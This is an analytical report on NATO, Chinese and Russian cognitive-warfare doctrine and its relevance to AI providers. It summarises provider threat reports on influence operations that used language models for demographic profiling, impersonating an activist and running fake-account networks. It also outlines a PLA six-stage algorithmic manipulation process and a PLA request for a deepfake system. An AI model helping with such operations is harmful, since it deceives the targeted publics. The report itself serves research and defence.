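# Military doctrines of cognitive warfare and what they imply for AI model providers

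## What cognitive warfare means, and why it concerns AI companies

Cognitive warfare is NATO's term, now in general use, for trying to gain an advantage over an opponent by affecting how people perceive, reason and decide. The Chinese military calls much the same thing cognitive domain operations, and Russian theorists use an older term, information confrontation. Armies have tried to confuse each other since ancient times. Cognitive warfare concerns AI companies because much of the work is reading, sorting, translating and writing text, which a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude) does cheaply for anyone with an account.

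Suppose a user pastes in four hundred social media posts from a town in another country and asks a model what people there are angry about, which age groups are angriest and which complaints come up most. An aid organisation might ask this before opening an office. A journalist might ask it too, or a defence researcher trying to work out whether a foreign disinformation campaign is working. Somebody planning that campaign would also ask it, probably in the same words. The posts are public, the summary is harmless by itself, and the company can't tell from the request how the answer will be used.

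In June 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, banned an account whose user gave Claude about 25 posts at a time and asked for each poster's likely demographic group, location and political leanings. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the results went into briefings in formal Arabic, with sentiment scores by Gulf nationality and recommended counternarratives. Separate work in the same account involved more than 255 synthetic social media accounts. Without those accounts and the counternarratives, much of the work could have passed for market research. Asking users what they are doing doesn't help much either. Another customer, which Anthropic traced to an Istanbul technology company, presented its product as a defensive tool against disinformation while running about a thousand fake accounts aimed at Malaysian politics.

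### What the term covers

NATO approved a Cognitive Warfare Concept in 2025. As quoted in the online Small Wars Journal, it defines cognitive warfare as "the fight for cognitive superiority", waged through coordinated military and non-military activities designed to "gain, maintain and protect cognitive advantage", at any point between peace and open war. This definition is very broad. It does not mention deception, and it counts protecting one's own side's judgement as part of the fight. Krewson (2025), the concept's architect, adds in *The Strategic Necessity of NATO's Cognitive Warfare Concept* that the target can be machine cognition as well as human cognition. An opponent may therefore attack an AI model as well as use one.

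Krewson's opening example is the chemical attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, in August 2013. Russian outlets, diplomats and fake accounts spread doubts about whether the attack was a false flag and whether the footage was staged. The United States, which had called the use of such weapons a "red line", backed away from strikes and accepted a Russian-brokered deal. Krewson treats this as a victory over an opponent's decision-making. She may be right, but she also notes that the false claims about Iraqi weapons had already left the public distrustful, and it is hard to say how much of the hesitation the Russian effort caused.

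Cognitive warfare has no settled definition. Hersch and Xu (2026) complain that writers define the term inconsistently and often fold it into information operations, which makes it difficult to judge when either side has gained an advantage. The US Congress ordered the Department of War to define it by March 31, 2026, but according to Small Wars Journal's *Cognitive Warfare Runs on Data* (2026), the deadline passed with no public definition. One outside proposal, in Small Wars Journal (2026), centres the definition on decisions. *Cognitive Warfare Runs on Data* centres it on personal data instead, arguing that algorithmic profiling at scale separates cognitive warfare from propaganda. If that is right, sorting a town's residents by what makes them angry is close to the core of cognitive warfare.

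An influence operation is an organised effort to shape opinion or decisions, typically while hiding who is behind it. The term is narrower than cognitive warfare, and it covers what AI companies police. Anthropic defines influence operations by the intent to deceive, distort or covertly influence. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes them as deceptive attempts to sway opinion or politics without revealing "the true identity or intentions" of the people responsible.

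Cognitive warfare and influence operations overlap, but each includes cases that the other does not. Krewson counts jamming a drone's video feed to confuse a commander as part of a cognitive campaign, though this need not involve an invented identity or a hidden sponsor. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes an influence operation with no evident military purpose, which used fake news pages and comments to defend an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina.

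In open public diplomacy, a government argues its case under its own name, for example through an ambassador's article or a foreign ministry's account. Influence operations usually hide their sponsor. Carnegie Endowment's *What Makes An Influence Operation Malign* suggests considering the quality of the content and what the audience is urged to do, as well as the transparency of the origin, and placing operations on a scale of acceptability. Transparency alone is not enough, because a government can spread falsehoods openly. In March 2022, for example, Russia's foreign ministry tweeted the false claim that Ukraine was purging evidence of a secret bioweapons programme (NDU Press, 2026).

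Psychological operations (PsyOps) are a specific military activity. NATO's *Cognitive Warfare*, a research report from the alliance's chief scientist, describes them as planned communication to approved audiences, meant to influence attitudes and behaviour for political and military ends. According to the report, cognitive warfare needs no specific audience or objective, involves civilians as much as soldiers, and often aims only to cause chaos below the threshold of armed conflict. Girodano (2026), who worked on NATO's early studies of cognitive warfare, recalls in *Cognitive Warfare 2026* that they already treated it as more than "PSYOPS with better tools". The distinction has some merit, but the comparison is a bit uneven, because the definition of PsyOps covers what NATO lets its own forces do, while the account of cognitive warfare mostly covers what opponents do to NATO.

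A cyberattack targets computers and the data on them. Hackers whom Anthropic linked to Russian espionage copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components without needing to change anyone's mind. An operation can also combine hacking with attempts to influence people. In reports that OpenAI read, Chinese operators listed smears, mass posting and hacking dissidents' livestreams among their tactics for silencing critics.

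### How much a military text can prove

Military writing on cognitive warfare contains many alarming statements, and how seriously to take them depends on who wrote them and with what authority. Doctrine is officially approved guidance on how a force fights. Commanders use it to plan and train, so it is the best written evidence of what a military intends, though a force can have doctrine for things it does badly or cannot yet do.

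An approved concept ranks a step lower. The leadership has endorsed a direction, but training, units and money may not follow. NATO's 2025 text is an approved concept. In September 2026 NDU Press, the publisher of the US National Defense University, published a call for the American military to add defensive cognitive warfare to its joint doctrine, which is decent evidence that the doctrine didn't yet include it.

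Textbooks show what officers learn, while journal and newspaper articles show what particular officers think or want their superiors to consider. *Exploring the Implications of Generative AI for Chinese Military Cyber-Enabled Influence Operations* (Beauchamp-Mustafaga, 2024) sorts Chinese writing in roughly this way. It cites articles in *PLA Daily*, the Chinese military's newspaper, that call command of cognition or cognitive domain operations the key to winning modern wars. But the military's official 2011 dictionary defines none of the new cognitive terms, and the 2020 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, a National Defense University textbook, lists space, networks, the deep sea, the polar regions, biology and intelligence as new domains of warfare. Beauchamp-Mustafaga concluded that the enthusiasts' view was not yet official.

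An article can carry more weight than its rank suggests if its authors belong to the unit that would do the work. In 2018, researchers at Base 311, the only Chinese military unit known to specialise in influence operations, published an article on the equipment needed for cognitive domain operations that mentioned social media platforms popular in Taiwan. Beauchamp-Mustafaga thinks it likely that this reflected preparations for Taiwan's elections that year. Krewson's article also carries some extra weight, though less, because she presumably knows what is in the concept she designed. It still includes the usual notice that the views are her own and not NATO policy.

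Procurement notices and patents are more relevant to capability. A procurement notice shows that an office has a need and probably a budget, but not whether the product was ever delivered or worked. A patent application shows that someone has described a method in enough detail to claim it, but the inventor may never build it, and perhaps no army wants it.

Sales material deserves at least as much caution. Krewson cites leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company with ties to state security agencies, which claims to have built virtual profiles of more than 2,000 American political figures. GoLaxy has a commercial incentive to make that claim. Vendors' claims can occasionally be checked. In 2023 journalists wrote about a brochure from the surveillance vendor S2T, found in leaked Colombian military files. Three years later, Anthropic found that the account producing the Arabic briefings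 was doing much of what the brochure advertised.

None of these texts can show that anyone has used a given tool in a given operation. As of February 2024, Beauchamp-Mustafaga had found Chinese military authors who were excited about generative AI, and he argued that their military was capable of adopting it. But he had no direct evidence that it had done so for influence operations. That evidence has to come from someone who can watch operators at work, as AI companies sometimes can.

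### What a provider can see

Most people use AI models as a hosted service, which runs on computers that the provider or its partners control, so the provider can usually examine both prompts and answers. A social media company usually sees an influence operation only once the posts are circulating, whereas a provider such as Anthropic may see it while the people behind it are still choosing targets and drafting.

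Identifying the user is harder. Operators hide their location with VPNs and register with foreign phone numbers, and one in Bangladesh used 29 Claude accounts. Some still reveal who they are, as when Iranian users who had disguised their location named their institutions and job titles in conversation with the model.

Anthropic writes that its visibility into a text "ends once it's live". After that, its investigators have to search the open web for matching posts, compare notes with other companies or rely on public reporting. In one OpenAI case, a user linked to Rybar, a Russian network on Telegram and X, asked ChatGPT for seven tweets in one prompt, and OpenAI later found six of them on X under six different accounts. The most viewed tweet had over 150,000 views and came from an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least viewed had 57 views and came from an account with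 827 followers. The difference in views was probably due to the accounts, and ChatGPT's logs contain no information about them.

With an open-weight model the developer loses sight of the drafting as well. The developer publishes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone can download them and run the model on their own machines, and no prompt ever goes back to the developer, who also has no account to ban. (If a cloud company hosts the same model for customers, the cloud company may be able to look. The developer still can't.)

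OpenAI has described a ChatGPT user associated with Chinese law enforcement who asked for help planning a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. ChatGPT refused, and the campaign apparently went ahead without its help. The user later asked ChatGPT to polish status reports, which mentioned teams experimenting with two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, on local machines. OpenAI could not confirm this claim, and knew of it only because the user had brought the reports to ChatGPT.

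Providers publish threat reports about some of the misuse they detect and stop. OpenAI's reports usually describe the actor (who seems to be behind the accounts), the behaviour (how they worked), the completions (what they got from the model) and the impact. The companies choose which cases to publish, but for hosted models these reports are about the closest an outsider can get to watching operators work.

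### The Breakout Scale

Both companies rate the impact of influence operations on the same six-category scale. *The Breakout Scale* (Nimmo, 2020) proposed it so that investigators could compare operations in real time using evidence others can check, mainly how many platforms and communities the material reaches and who repeats it.

| Category | What it takes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One | The operation stays in one community on one platform | Anthropic banned a Kenyan operator who made batches of 50 tweets, many of them praising the energy minister; they never got beyond fake accounts and local influencers |
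| Two | It spreads in one community across several platforms, or in several communities on one platform | A French advertising agency ran about 70 fake news sites with matching X accounts and published at least 8,913 articles, to little response |
| Three | It reaches several communities on several platforms | Videos matching invented Bengali-language news turned up on multiple Facebook, YouTube and TikTok accounts |
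| Four | Mainstream media amplify it | Argentine news sites ran some of the articles from the campaign for the alleged cult leader, which OpenAI put at the low end of this category |
| Five | Celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people amplify it | Invented: a presidential candidate repeats a fake site's story at a rally |
| Six | It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence | Invented: a government suspends an aid programme because of a forged letter |

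The last two examples are invented because neither Anthropic's September 2026 report nor OpenAI's of February 2026 rates any operation above Four.

The ratings track where material travels. Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale* presents this as an advantage, because analysts don't have to measure whether the targets changed their behaviour. This makes the scale practical, but it also means that an operation with a tiny audience can rate highly. Facebook posts in the cult leader campaign typically drew fewer than ten reactions, yet a few placements in regional news outlets were enough for a Category Four rating. The Rybar-linked network was rated Category Three despite a tweet with 150,000 views, because OpenAI saw no mainstream outlet pick up its content.

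*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* makes the more basic complaint that the scale suits operations seeking to go viral but works poorly for those that don't need wide exposure. One of Anthropic's own cases illustrates this. People with links to the Mojahedin, an exiled Iranian opposition group, had Claude study about 8,400 of a real activist's Telegram posts and then hold live political conversations with his contacts in his name. The impersonating accounts also sent a fabricated breaking-news headline to more than 30 contacts at once. Anthropic rated the operation a Two, which is fair by the rules of the scale. But some of those contacts were inside Iran, where acting on a false message from a trusted person could have much worse consequences than anything that came of the articles in Argentina.

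## Chinese military writing on cognitive domain operations

In the mid-2000s the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military, grouped its ideas about influencing people under the "three warfares". Public opinion warfare uses the media to win support at home and abroad. Psychological warfare wears down an opponent's will to fight, and legal warfare uses legal arguments to justify one's own actions and restrict the opponent's. Manipulating social media fell under public opinion warfare. Beauchamp-Mustafaga told a US congressional commission that since the late 2010s the PLA has increasingly used a wider concept for this work, cognitive domain operations.

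The newer concept divides war into three domains. The physical domain contains troops, ships and weapons; the information domain contains data and the networks that carry it; and the cognitive domain contains what people feel, believe and decide. A navy that wants an enemy fleet to turn back can sink some of its ships, feed false readings to its radar, or persuade its admiral or the voters back home that the fight isn't worth it. Some PLA authors, often specialists in influence, think the third option matters most, because a war can end when one side decides to give up, even if it could still fight.

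### How the concept grew

The three domains are an American idea. *How China Wins the Cognitive Domain*, published by the China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force think tank, traces the cognitive domain to a 2001 Pentagon report to Congress on "network centric warfare". Beauchamp-Mustafaga's *Cognitive Domain Operations* (2019) describes three phases in how PLA authors then used the idea. Around 2005 they wrote mainly about how commanders make decisions in wartime and said little about the internet. Between 2013 and 2016 they worried that the United States would use social media to bring down the Chinese Communist Party, as they believed it had done to other governments in the Arab Spring. They began applying the idea to foreign populations in peacetime only after that.

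Zeng Huafeng of the National University of Defense Technology and Shi Haiming developed much of the theory in the middle phase. They wrote about "national cognitive security" in 2013, and a year later the Academy of Military Science, a leading PLA research body, published their book on "mind superiority". Zeng told *PLA Daily* there were four ways to win it: manipulating perceptions through propaganda, cutting people off from their historical memory, changing how elites think, and taking apart the symbols that hold a nation together.

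Because the idea grew out of fear, many Chinese texts on influence are nominally about American activities. In July 2023, for example, Zhang Guangsheng wrote that the US government was working on an "influence machine" that would combine generated content, personalised targeting and intensive distribution. PLA authors were proposing a very similar system for their own use. The fear seems sincere, but Beauchamp-Mustafaga warns against treating it as a sign that the PLA has no offensive plans, since PLA authors routinely discuss new technology as a threat first.

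Cognitive domain operations also cover much more than messages. In August 2018, researchers at the National University of Defense Technology listed six technologies for the cognitive domain, including light waves and microwaves that confuse people or make them hallucinate, subliminal messages, and ways of sharpening one's own soldiers' thinking. Some of this is speculative, and language models have no obvious role in most of it.

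The link to AI comes from a separate and better established idea, "intelligentized warfare". *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) explains it as the last of three steps that Xi Jinping set out in 2020. Mechanization gives the PLA modern weapons in large numbers. Informatization digitises and connects them, which produces more data than people can handle. Intelligentization uses AI to manage that data, automate weapons and speed up decisions. Cognitive domain operations are meant to play the role in this AI era that the three warfares played in the previous one.

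Intelligentization has the backing of China's leader, and officers treat it as settled. Chai Shan, a military author, calls intelligentized air combat inevitable. The China Aerospace Studies Institute translated his text and, according to The Washington Times (2026), described it as having "the imprimatur of orthodoxy". The claim that the cognitive domain decides wars had no such backing as of early 2024, but it has respectable sponsors, including the Academy of Military Science, which published "Taking the Pulse of Cognitive Domain Operations". That text sets out eight characteristics of such operations, but it is still research and does not bind any commander.

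### Algorithmic cognitive warfare, step by step

*Exploration of the Efficacy Mechanism and Key Technologies of Algorithmic Cognitive Warfare* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives the most detailed Chinese account of how an AI-assisted operation would run. Five researchers at the Air Force Early Warning Academy in Wuhan wrote the academic article, which appeared in a journal run by an institute of China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned defence company. The work had a grant from the National Social Science Fund, which shows that someone in the state thought the subject worth funding, but not that the state has adopted the plan.

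*The evolution and development trends of cognitive domain operations* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up published in a journal of the National University of Defense Technology, describes algorithmic cognitive warfare as the third stage in a long history. In its account, the first stage was psychological warfare, which depended on clever stratagems. Mass media then made propaganda central, and social media has now made algorithms central. SCSP (the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank) points out in its 2024 analysis of this literature that "algorithms" covers two quite different things here, the software an operator uses to study people and the recommendation system that decides what a social media user sees. The recommendation system normally belongs to the platform, so the operator has to work with it from outside.

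These operations depend on data. Li Hao, one of the academy's researchers, wrote in 2024 with two co-authors that algorithms are the core of this kind of warfare but "intelligence information is the key". They wanted to use data such as shopping histories and travel habits to find hidden connections between people and events. Public posts would supply only part of this data, and SCSP notes that the PLA would have to buy or steal much of the rest. SCSP suggests that the thefts of personal records from Marriott, Equifax and the US government's personnel office, which American officials attribute to China, fit the plan well. They do, but they happened years before these articles appeared, and spies have many other uses for such records.

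The operator uses the data to build a "user portrait", which describes a person's psychological state or, for a society, maps which groups exist, what they believe and how they are connected. The operator needs these portraits before writing anything because a story that angers one group may please another.

The next stage is attracting attention. The paper calls for content that fits the target's mood and needs at that moment, rather than fixed traits such as age or party, and predicts that large language models will write it quickly. In the following stage, "suggesting reference", algorithms spread the chosen issue and steer the discussion so that the issue's popularity looks natural. The target should believe that he has reached an independent judgement. This resembles reflexive control, the Soviet and Russian theory of getting an opponent to freely choose what one wants him to choose.

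The remaining three stages concern groups. In "inducing reaction", recommendation systems bring people who have responded in the desired way into new clusters, which Chinese authors call "information cocoons", a term coined by the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein. "Timely intervention" means sending further messages if a cluster starts to drift. In the last stage, "supervising gratification", the operator monitors the satisfaction that members get from belonging and policing one another. The operator also sends test messages into the group and records the responses to build a model of how the group works. These measurements can then guide the next round of messages.

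In theory, this is a complete cycle from collection to adjustment, but Chinese authors offer little support for the general approach. One of them cites Cambridge Analytica, the consultancy that obtained data from millions of Facebook profiles for political campaigns, as proof that algorithms can sway political outcomes. The scandal established that the firm had the data, but whether its profiles changed many votes is much disputed.

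In 2022, the civilian scholar Fang Xingdong drew a more practical lesson from the war in Ukraine. He argued that Russia had relied on a grand historical story while Ukraine used social media more effectively to show how it differed from Russia, and he urged less ideology and propaganda in efforts to shape opinion. Researchers in Taiwan saw a similar approach in Chinese efforts around the island's 2024 election, where unattributed accounts pushed local complaints about corruption and the cost of living. The operators may have read Fang, or they may have noticed for themselves that people were ignoring the official slogans.

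Parts of the plan are older than ChatGPT. Li Bicheng, a researcher who spent most of his career at PLA institutes, began designing a system for creating and distributing false content online by 2016. In 2019 he and a co-author from Base 311, the PLA's influence unit, complained that its posts were mechanical and ignored the supposed author's personality, job or age, so platforms easily spotted and deleted them. They wanted software that could write suitable posts and choose when to publish them. Language was another weak point. In 2017 a graduate student at a PLA political institute published advice on making mainland Chinese sound more Taiwanese on PTT, a popular bulletin board in Taiwan, because readers there noticed the difference at once. A graduate student's article is among the least authoritative kinds of military text, but this one describes work that somebody evidently had to do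 by hand.

### What military authors made of ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but PLA authors seem to have paid it little attention until the following March, after which they wrote a lot about it. Chen Dongheng and Xu Yan called generative AI a new weapon for cognitive confrontation in *PLA Daily* in April 2023. Zhou Zhongyuan and colleagues, from a state institute that builds command systems for the PLA, wrote that same month that automated accounts with personalities and political leanings could reply to people and hold long conversations. They expected such accounts to be harder to spot and more influential than the paid human commenters China already used.

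In June 2023, Chen Changxiao and Li Hao, who published the six-stage process that December, wrote in the magazine *Military Digest* that ChatGPT would allow "precision cognitive attacks". By this they meant working out an individual's preferences from large amounts of data, then producing and delivering material to match. They also thought it would make splitting a society into small groups cheaper and harder to notice, because operators would no longer have to use topics that were already trending, as the older method required.

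Chen's team republished the same text in another journal a month later, and Zhou reused his April article in July. Counting Chinese articles on ChatGPT therefore overstates how many people were thinking about it. The articles also give only individual researchers' views. Beauchamp-Mustafaga found relatively few from the Strategic Support Force, the branch that then included Base 311 and would probably have supported the development of such tools.

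Reservations about generative AI appeared almost immediately. In March 2023, Hu Xiaofeng, a well-known PLA researcher, warned in *PLA Daily* against both underestimating and overestimating the technology. He cited problems with training data, opaque reasoning and doubts about how far people could trust the output. Other authors repeated these concerns. One article observed that models struggle with puns, cultural symbols and historical allusions, and that they make things up. For someone writing propaganda in a foreign language, the difficulty with wordplay and cultural references is more serious than the fabrication.

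PLA authors also suspected that Western models would quietly pass Western values on to their users, and one article described how such a model could change people's thinking without their knowledge. Some Chinese experts recounted asking ChatGPT where COVID-19 originated and getting the answer "China". Beauchamp-Mustafaga found no PLA author proposing that China do the same with its own public models, but he pointed out that Chinese censorship rules would push those models towards the Party's views anyway.

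Zhou's team estimated in April 2023 that Chinese companies were two to three years behind ChatGPT, and that military suppliers lagged well behind those companies. That estimate is long out of date. By early 2025 the PLA was very likely adopting models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, according to *Artificial Eyes*, the threat intelligence company Recorded Future's report on the Chinese military's use of generative AI.

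### Agents, simulated populations and second thoughts

Most Chinese military writing about AI since 2024 has been about topics other than cognitive warfare. Wang and colleagues studied more than 100 articles published in 16 PLA-linked journals and newspapers between January 2024 and July 2025. The main subject was the kill chain, the steps from finding a target to destroying it, and logistics was also common. The researchers chose these topics because earlier studies had already covered cognitive warfare, so their sample may understate interest in influence. But Takagi (2026), in *How China Views the Cognitive Element of a War for Taiwan*, found the same emphasis in *PLA Daily* essays on military theory from 2023 and 2024. Those essays did discuss cognitive domain operations, mainly as a way to persuade large numbers of people.

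The newer work on influence has moved from single messages to agents, meaning AI systems that remember, plan and act over time. *Social Cognition Simulation with Large Language Model-driven Agents* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews attempts to simulate a society with such agents, each given a set of personal attributes. Researchers collect data, let the agents interact and evaluate the result from several angles. The review includes military science among the applications, alongside sociology and economics. It also discusses how hard it is to match a simulation to reality and to explain why an agent behaves as it does.

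A propagandist could use a simulated town to test ten versions of a story and release only the one that worked. An emergency planner could use the same town to test flood warnings. The survey is academic work on a general method, and its military relevance depends on who uses that method.

In *China's cognitive war machine*, the blogger Krypt3ia (2026) reports that researchers at the Academy of Military Science and the PLA's National Defense University published papers in February 2026 on simulating human behaviour and social networks in this way. According to the same post, the Chinese Institute of Command and Control wrote in a May 2026 publication that it expected cognitive warfare to enter a stage of "large-model cognitive agents", which would maintain artificial identities, remember earlier conversations and coordinate with one another. If the post is accurate, this updates Zhou's 2023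 idea of accounts with personalities. The post is a second-hand summary on a personal blog, so it deserves less weight than the Chinese papers themselves.

Other recent Chinese work is defensive, at least on its face. *Five Rooms in Use* (Ji and Li, 2026) proposes using large AI models to give early warning of threats to China's cognitive security. (The title mistranslates a phrase from Sun Tzu about using five kinds of spy together.) Ji and Li both work at the police's national university, so this is not a military text. *Cognitive Warfare in Great Power Competition* (Wang and Ding, 2026) presents cognitive warfare as an instrument the West uses against China, then discusses how China should build its own system. Wang and Ding work at a Renmin University think tank and have no military rank, so their article shows that the subject has spread well beyond the PLA.

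The PLA's doubts about AI have become more specific. Wang and colleagues found authors complaining of scarce data, weak algorithms and commanders who don't understand the technology. Some feared that AI would trap their own officers in the kind of information cocoons that Chen's team hoped to create for the enemy. *PLA Daily* has also warned about sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to tell users what they want to hear. The newspaper called it a "severe threat" to a military that relies increasingly on automated systems, Liu Zhen reported in the South China Morning Post.

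This last worry applies to influence operations, because an officer who asks a model whether his campaign is working would probably like to hear that it is.

### What the PLA has tried to buy and patent

For *China's Military AI Wish List* (2026), Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. The requests range from language models to autonomous vehicles, and the researchers manually reviewed a large subset. They did not count how many concerned the cognitive domain, and they describe only about seven of those individually.

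Those few requests are surprisingly explicit. In one, the PLA sought an "intelligent deepfake system" that would gather public video, audio, images and text in at least ten languages into a "fake sample library". Users could search the library, replace faces and heads in videos, and generate artificial scenes with sound. In another, the PLA wanted to detect deepfakes, and specified four detection models and three sets of test data. A library of fakes is also useful for training a detector, so the first request may have been partly defensive, but the face-replacement functions suggest that the system was also meant for making fakes.

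Some of the intended audiences were inside China. One notice was for portable deepfake systems for use in Tibet. Another combined such systems with translation loudspeakers, vehicle-mounted speakers and drones that make public announcements.

Three further requests correspond to stages of the process that Chen's team described.

| Request | What the PLA wanted | Corresponding stage |
|---|---|---|
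| Collection of "cognitive domain information" | A system that uses a large language model to gather material from across the internet and analyse targets in depth | User portrait |
| Social engineering simulation | Many simulated agents on which to develop ways of manipulating people into giving up sensitive information | No exact match; the results could feed user portraits |
| Cognitive operations platform | Models and displays of how information spreads through online networks, how opinion changes and how a campaign unfolds | Timely intervention, supervising gratification |

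The notices match the article only loosely, and nothing indicates that the officials who wrote them had read it. But PLA offices were asking firms for the components of such a system in the same two years that PLA authors were describing one.

Most requests in the whole collection had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months. Probasco and colleagues interpret this as experimentation and prototyping, and they think the PLA published such explicit notices to reach commercial firms that don't usually work with it. The sample contains no classified documents, so the most sensitive projects are probably missing. The notices are no longer online, and the researchers withheld citations to individual documents because of their sensitivity, so other people can't easily check the translations or see who won the contracts.

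Patents are weaker evidence. Beauchamp-Mustafaga found PLA patents on cognitive domain technology from 2018 onwards. The later patents in Recorded Future's study deal with intelligence: writing reports from public sources, processing satellite images and extracting events from text. In a December 2024 patent application, a state-owned defence institute proposed training a military language model on several kinds of intelligence, from intercepted signals to reports from human sources, so that it could help at every step from collection to decision.

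Intelligence work with public sources is close to influence work, because a model that can summarise a foreign country's press for an intelligence analyst can also do so for a propagandist. In 2024, researchers from the Academy of Military Science and other institutions adapted Llama 13B, an open-weight model from Meta, for military intelligence from public sources. They considered existing models too prone to hallucination to use directly in this work. Recorded Future concludes that the PLA and its suppliers have very likely used models from Meta, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba, among others. Its evidence that the PLA uses DeepSeek's models for intelligence is a contractor's claim to have supplied a tool based on one.

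### Has the writing become practice?

Sceptics think the PLA's theory is far ahead of its practice. *What's so Intelligent About China's Warfare?* (2026), from the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution, argues that PLA writers often treat AI as a shortcut to make up for immature doctrine and a lack of combat experience. The PLA last fought a major war in 1979. Takagi writes that China's most ambitious ideas, such as intimidating elites or directly manipulating senior decision-makers, "remain largely theoretical". He doesn't say the same about mass persuasion, a less ambitious goal and the one language models would help with most.

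Political control is the more interesting objection. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing's War Strategy* argues that Chinese officers are reluctant to give superiors bad news, and that AI systems trained on their reports will be too optimistic as a result. Leaders who depend on those systems could then overrate their own side. The argument is mainly about predicting battles, and it rests on a guess about what Xi Jinping is told. But it also applies fairly well to influence operations, because the later stages of Chen's process depend entirely on honest measurement of how people respond.

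Even covert Chinese operations apparently have to stay within talking points that the Party accepts, so a model that might produce forbidden content is a risk to whoever uses it. Beauchamp-Mustafaga thought this might put PLA units off generative AI, or lead them to spend time on politically reliable models that perform worse. But he also thought that the PLA did not need the best models, and that even the original version of ChatGPT would meet its basic needs. This seems right, because a unit whose posts sound mechanical gains a lot from even a mediocre model, and current models are far better than the ones he had in mind.

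Some American analysts, by contrast, regard the matter as settled. Brendan Mulvaney, who directs the China Aerospace Studies Institute, wrote in a study quoted by The Washington Times (2025) that the PLA is "right now, as you read this" trying to shape the cognitive battlefield before any shooting starts. He includes military activity around Taiwan, and on that definition he is surely correct, because flying bombers near Taiwan is meant to affect what people there think. It doesn't follow that the PLA has a working version of the AI system that PLA writers describe.

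Evidence from Taiwan comes closer to showing the Chinese military's theory in practice, but it doesn't establish that the military was responsible. Taiwan's National Security Bureau reported a sharp increase in Chinese disinformation and bot activity in 2025. Before the January 2024 election, Taiwanese officials said that China was producing videos of President Tsai Ing-wen with AI-generated voices and fake presenters, though the campaign reportedly gained little traction. The officials attributed the videos to the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. The increase in bot activity could be the work of the ministry, the military or the Chinese police, who have also run influence operations.

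The procurement notices are the best evidence that the PLA has done more than write articles, because they show military offices trying to buy the tools. The notices stop at the end of 2024, before a supplier would have delivered on the latest requests. Outsiders still lack a case that connects one of those tools to a PLA unit and a live operation. Taiwan gave no public evidence for its most specific accusation against the military, that the Strategic Support Force interfered in the 2018 election through social media. The PLA has since broken up that force, and SCSP can only suggest where Base 311 may have gone.

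## Russian writing on information confrontation and reflexive control

Information confrontation is the Russian term for a continuous struggle over information, covering both technical systems and people's minds. It has been in documents approved at the highest level for about a decade, whereas cognitive domain operations still lacked full official backing in early 2024. But the Russian documents are vague about methods. Most of what outsiders believe about Russian methods comes from the Soviet theory of reflexive control, officers' journal articles, and Western analysts who try to fit it all together.

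### One struggle with two halves

Russian doctrine treats technical and psychological operations as two halves of the same activity, information confrontation. For example, an army that wants to disrupt a neighbour's mobilisation could attack the computers that send out call-up notices, or it could convince reservists that their officers have already fled. Western governments tend to treat the first as a cybersecurity problem and the second as a propaganda problem.

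*The Doctrine of Information Security of the Russian Federation* (Kamusella, 2026) summarises a 2011 text by Russia's Ministry of Defence on the armed forces' work in the "information space". The ministry defined information war as a confrontation between states that includes both damage to information systems and mass psychological influence, intended to destabilise a society or force decisions on it. It counted intelligence, deception, electronic warfare and the protection of Russia's own systems as parts of the armed forces' work in this space. *Formovanie strategického rozhodovania bez použitia sily* (Vavríková, 2026), a Slovak comparison of NATO and Russian doctrine, notes that the 2011 text covers peacetime as well as war.

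Two higher-ranking documents followed, Russia's Military Doctrine (2014) and Information Security Doctrine (2016). The table compares the threats they list with the activities they call for. It also includes the 2016 Foreign Policy Concept, based on Kamusella's description, and the 2021 National Security Strategy, based on Vavríková's.

| Document | Threat to Russia | What Russia should do |
|---|---|---|
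| Military Doctrine, 2014 | "Subversive information activities" against the population, especially the young | Improve its means of information warfare |
| Information Security Doctrine, 2016 | Foreign intelligence services using psychological tools to destabilise countries; pressure on young Russians' values | Upgrade the "forces and means of information confrontation" |
| Foreign Policy Concept, 2016 | Information threats in general | Develop effective ways to influence foreign public opinion; support Russian media abroad |
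| National Security Strategy, 2021 | Foreign psychological operations and ideological influence | Develop forces and means of information confrontation |

The two doctrines say much more about threats to Russia than about what Russia would do to others. The Military Doctrine gives one line, in a list of equipment tasks, to improving the means of information warfare. It also counts information among Russia's own non-violent instruments and promises to exhaust these before using force. It describes modern conflicts as combining military force with informational measures and the "protest potential of the population". An officer could read that description as a warning about what others do or as advice on what Russia should do.

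### Why the documents describe it as defence

Russian leaders have reasons to feel vulnerable. During the First Chechen War (1994-1996), independent and foreign journalists exposed military failures and civilian deaths, and many Russian officials concluded that they had lost the information war despite having a far stronger army. Kamusella treats this as one of the origins of the first Information Security Doctrine, which Putin approved in September 2000. Popular uprisings in Georgia in 2003 and Ukraine in 2004 removed governments in countries that Moscow wanted to control. In December 2011, tens of thousands of people, many of them young and organised through social media, protested in Moscow against election fraud.

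Pynnöniemi describes the 2016 doctrine's outlook as that of a "besieged fortress", and this outlook has lasted. In October 2026, Putin told a meeting on information security that Russia faced direct and "hybrid" aggression from abroad, and he called for ways to monitor the country's dependence on foreign platforms, according to the government newspaper *Rossiyskaya Gazeta* (Latukhina, 2026).

The defensive wording is also convenient. The Moscow Times (2015) argued that the new Military Doctrine allowed the authorities to define any civil protest as aggression by a foreign enemy. Abroad, Russia has campaigned at the United Nations since 1998 for rules on information security, and publishing plans to manipulate other countries would not help its case. Most countries describe their armed forces as defensive, and Vavríková points out that Russia's wording doesn't exclude active operations against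 outsiders and that forces built for protection can serve other purposes. The documents are therefore compatible with a large offensive programme, but they are poor evidence of what such a programme contains.

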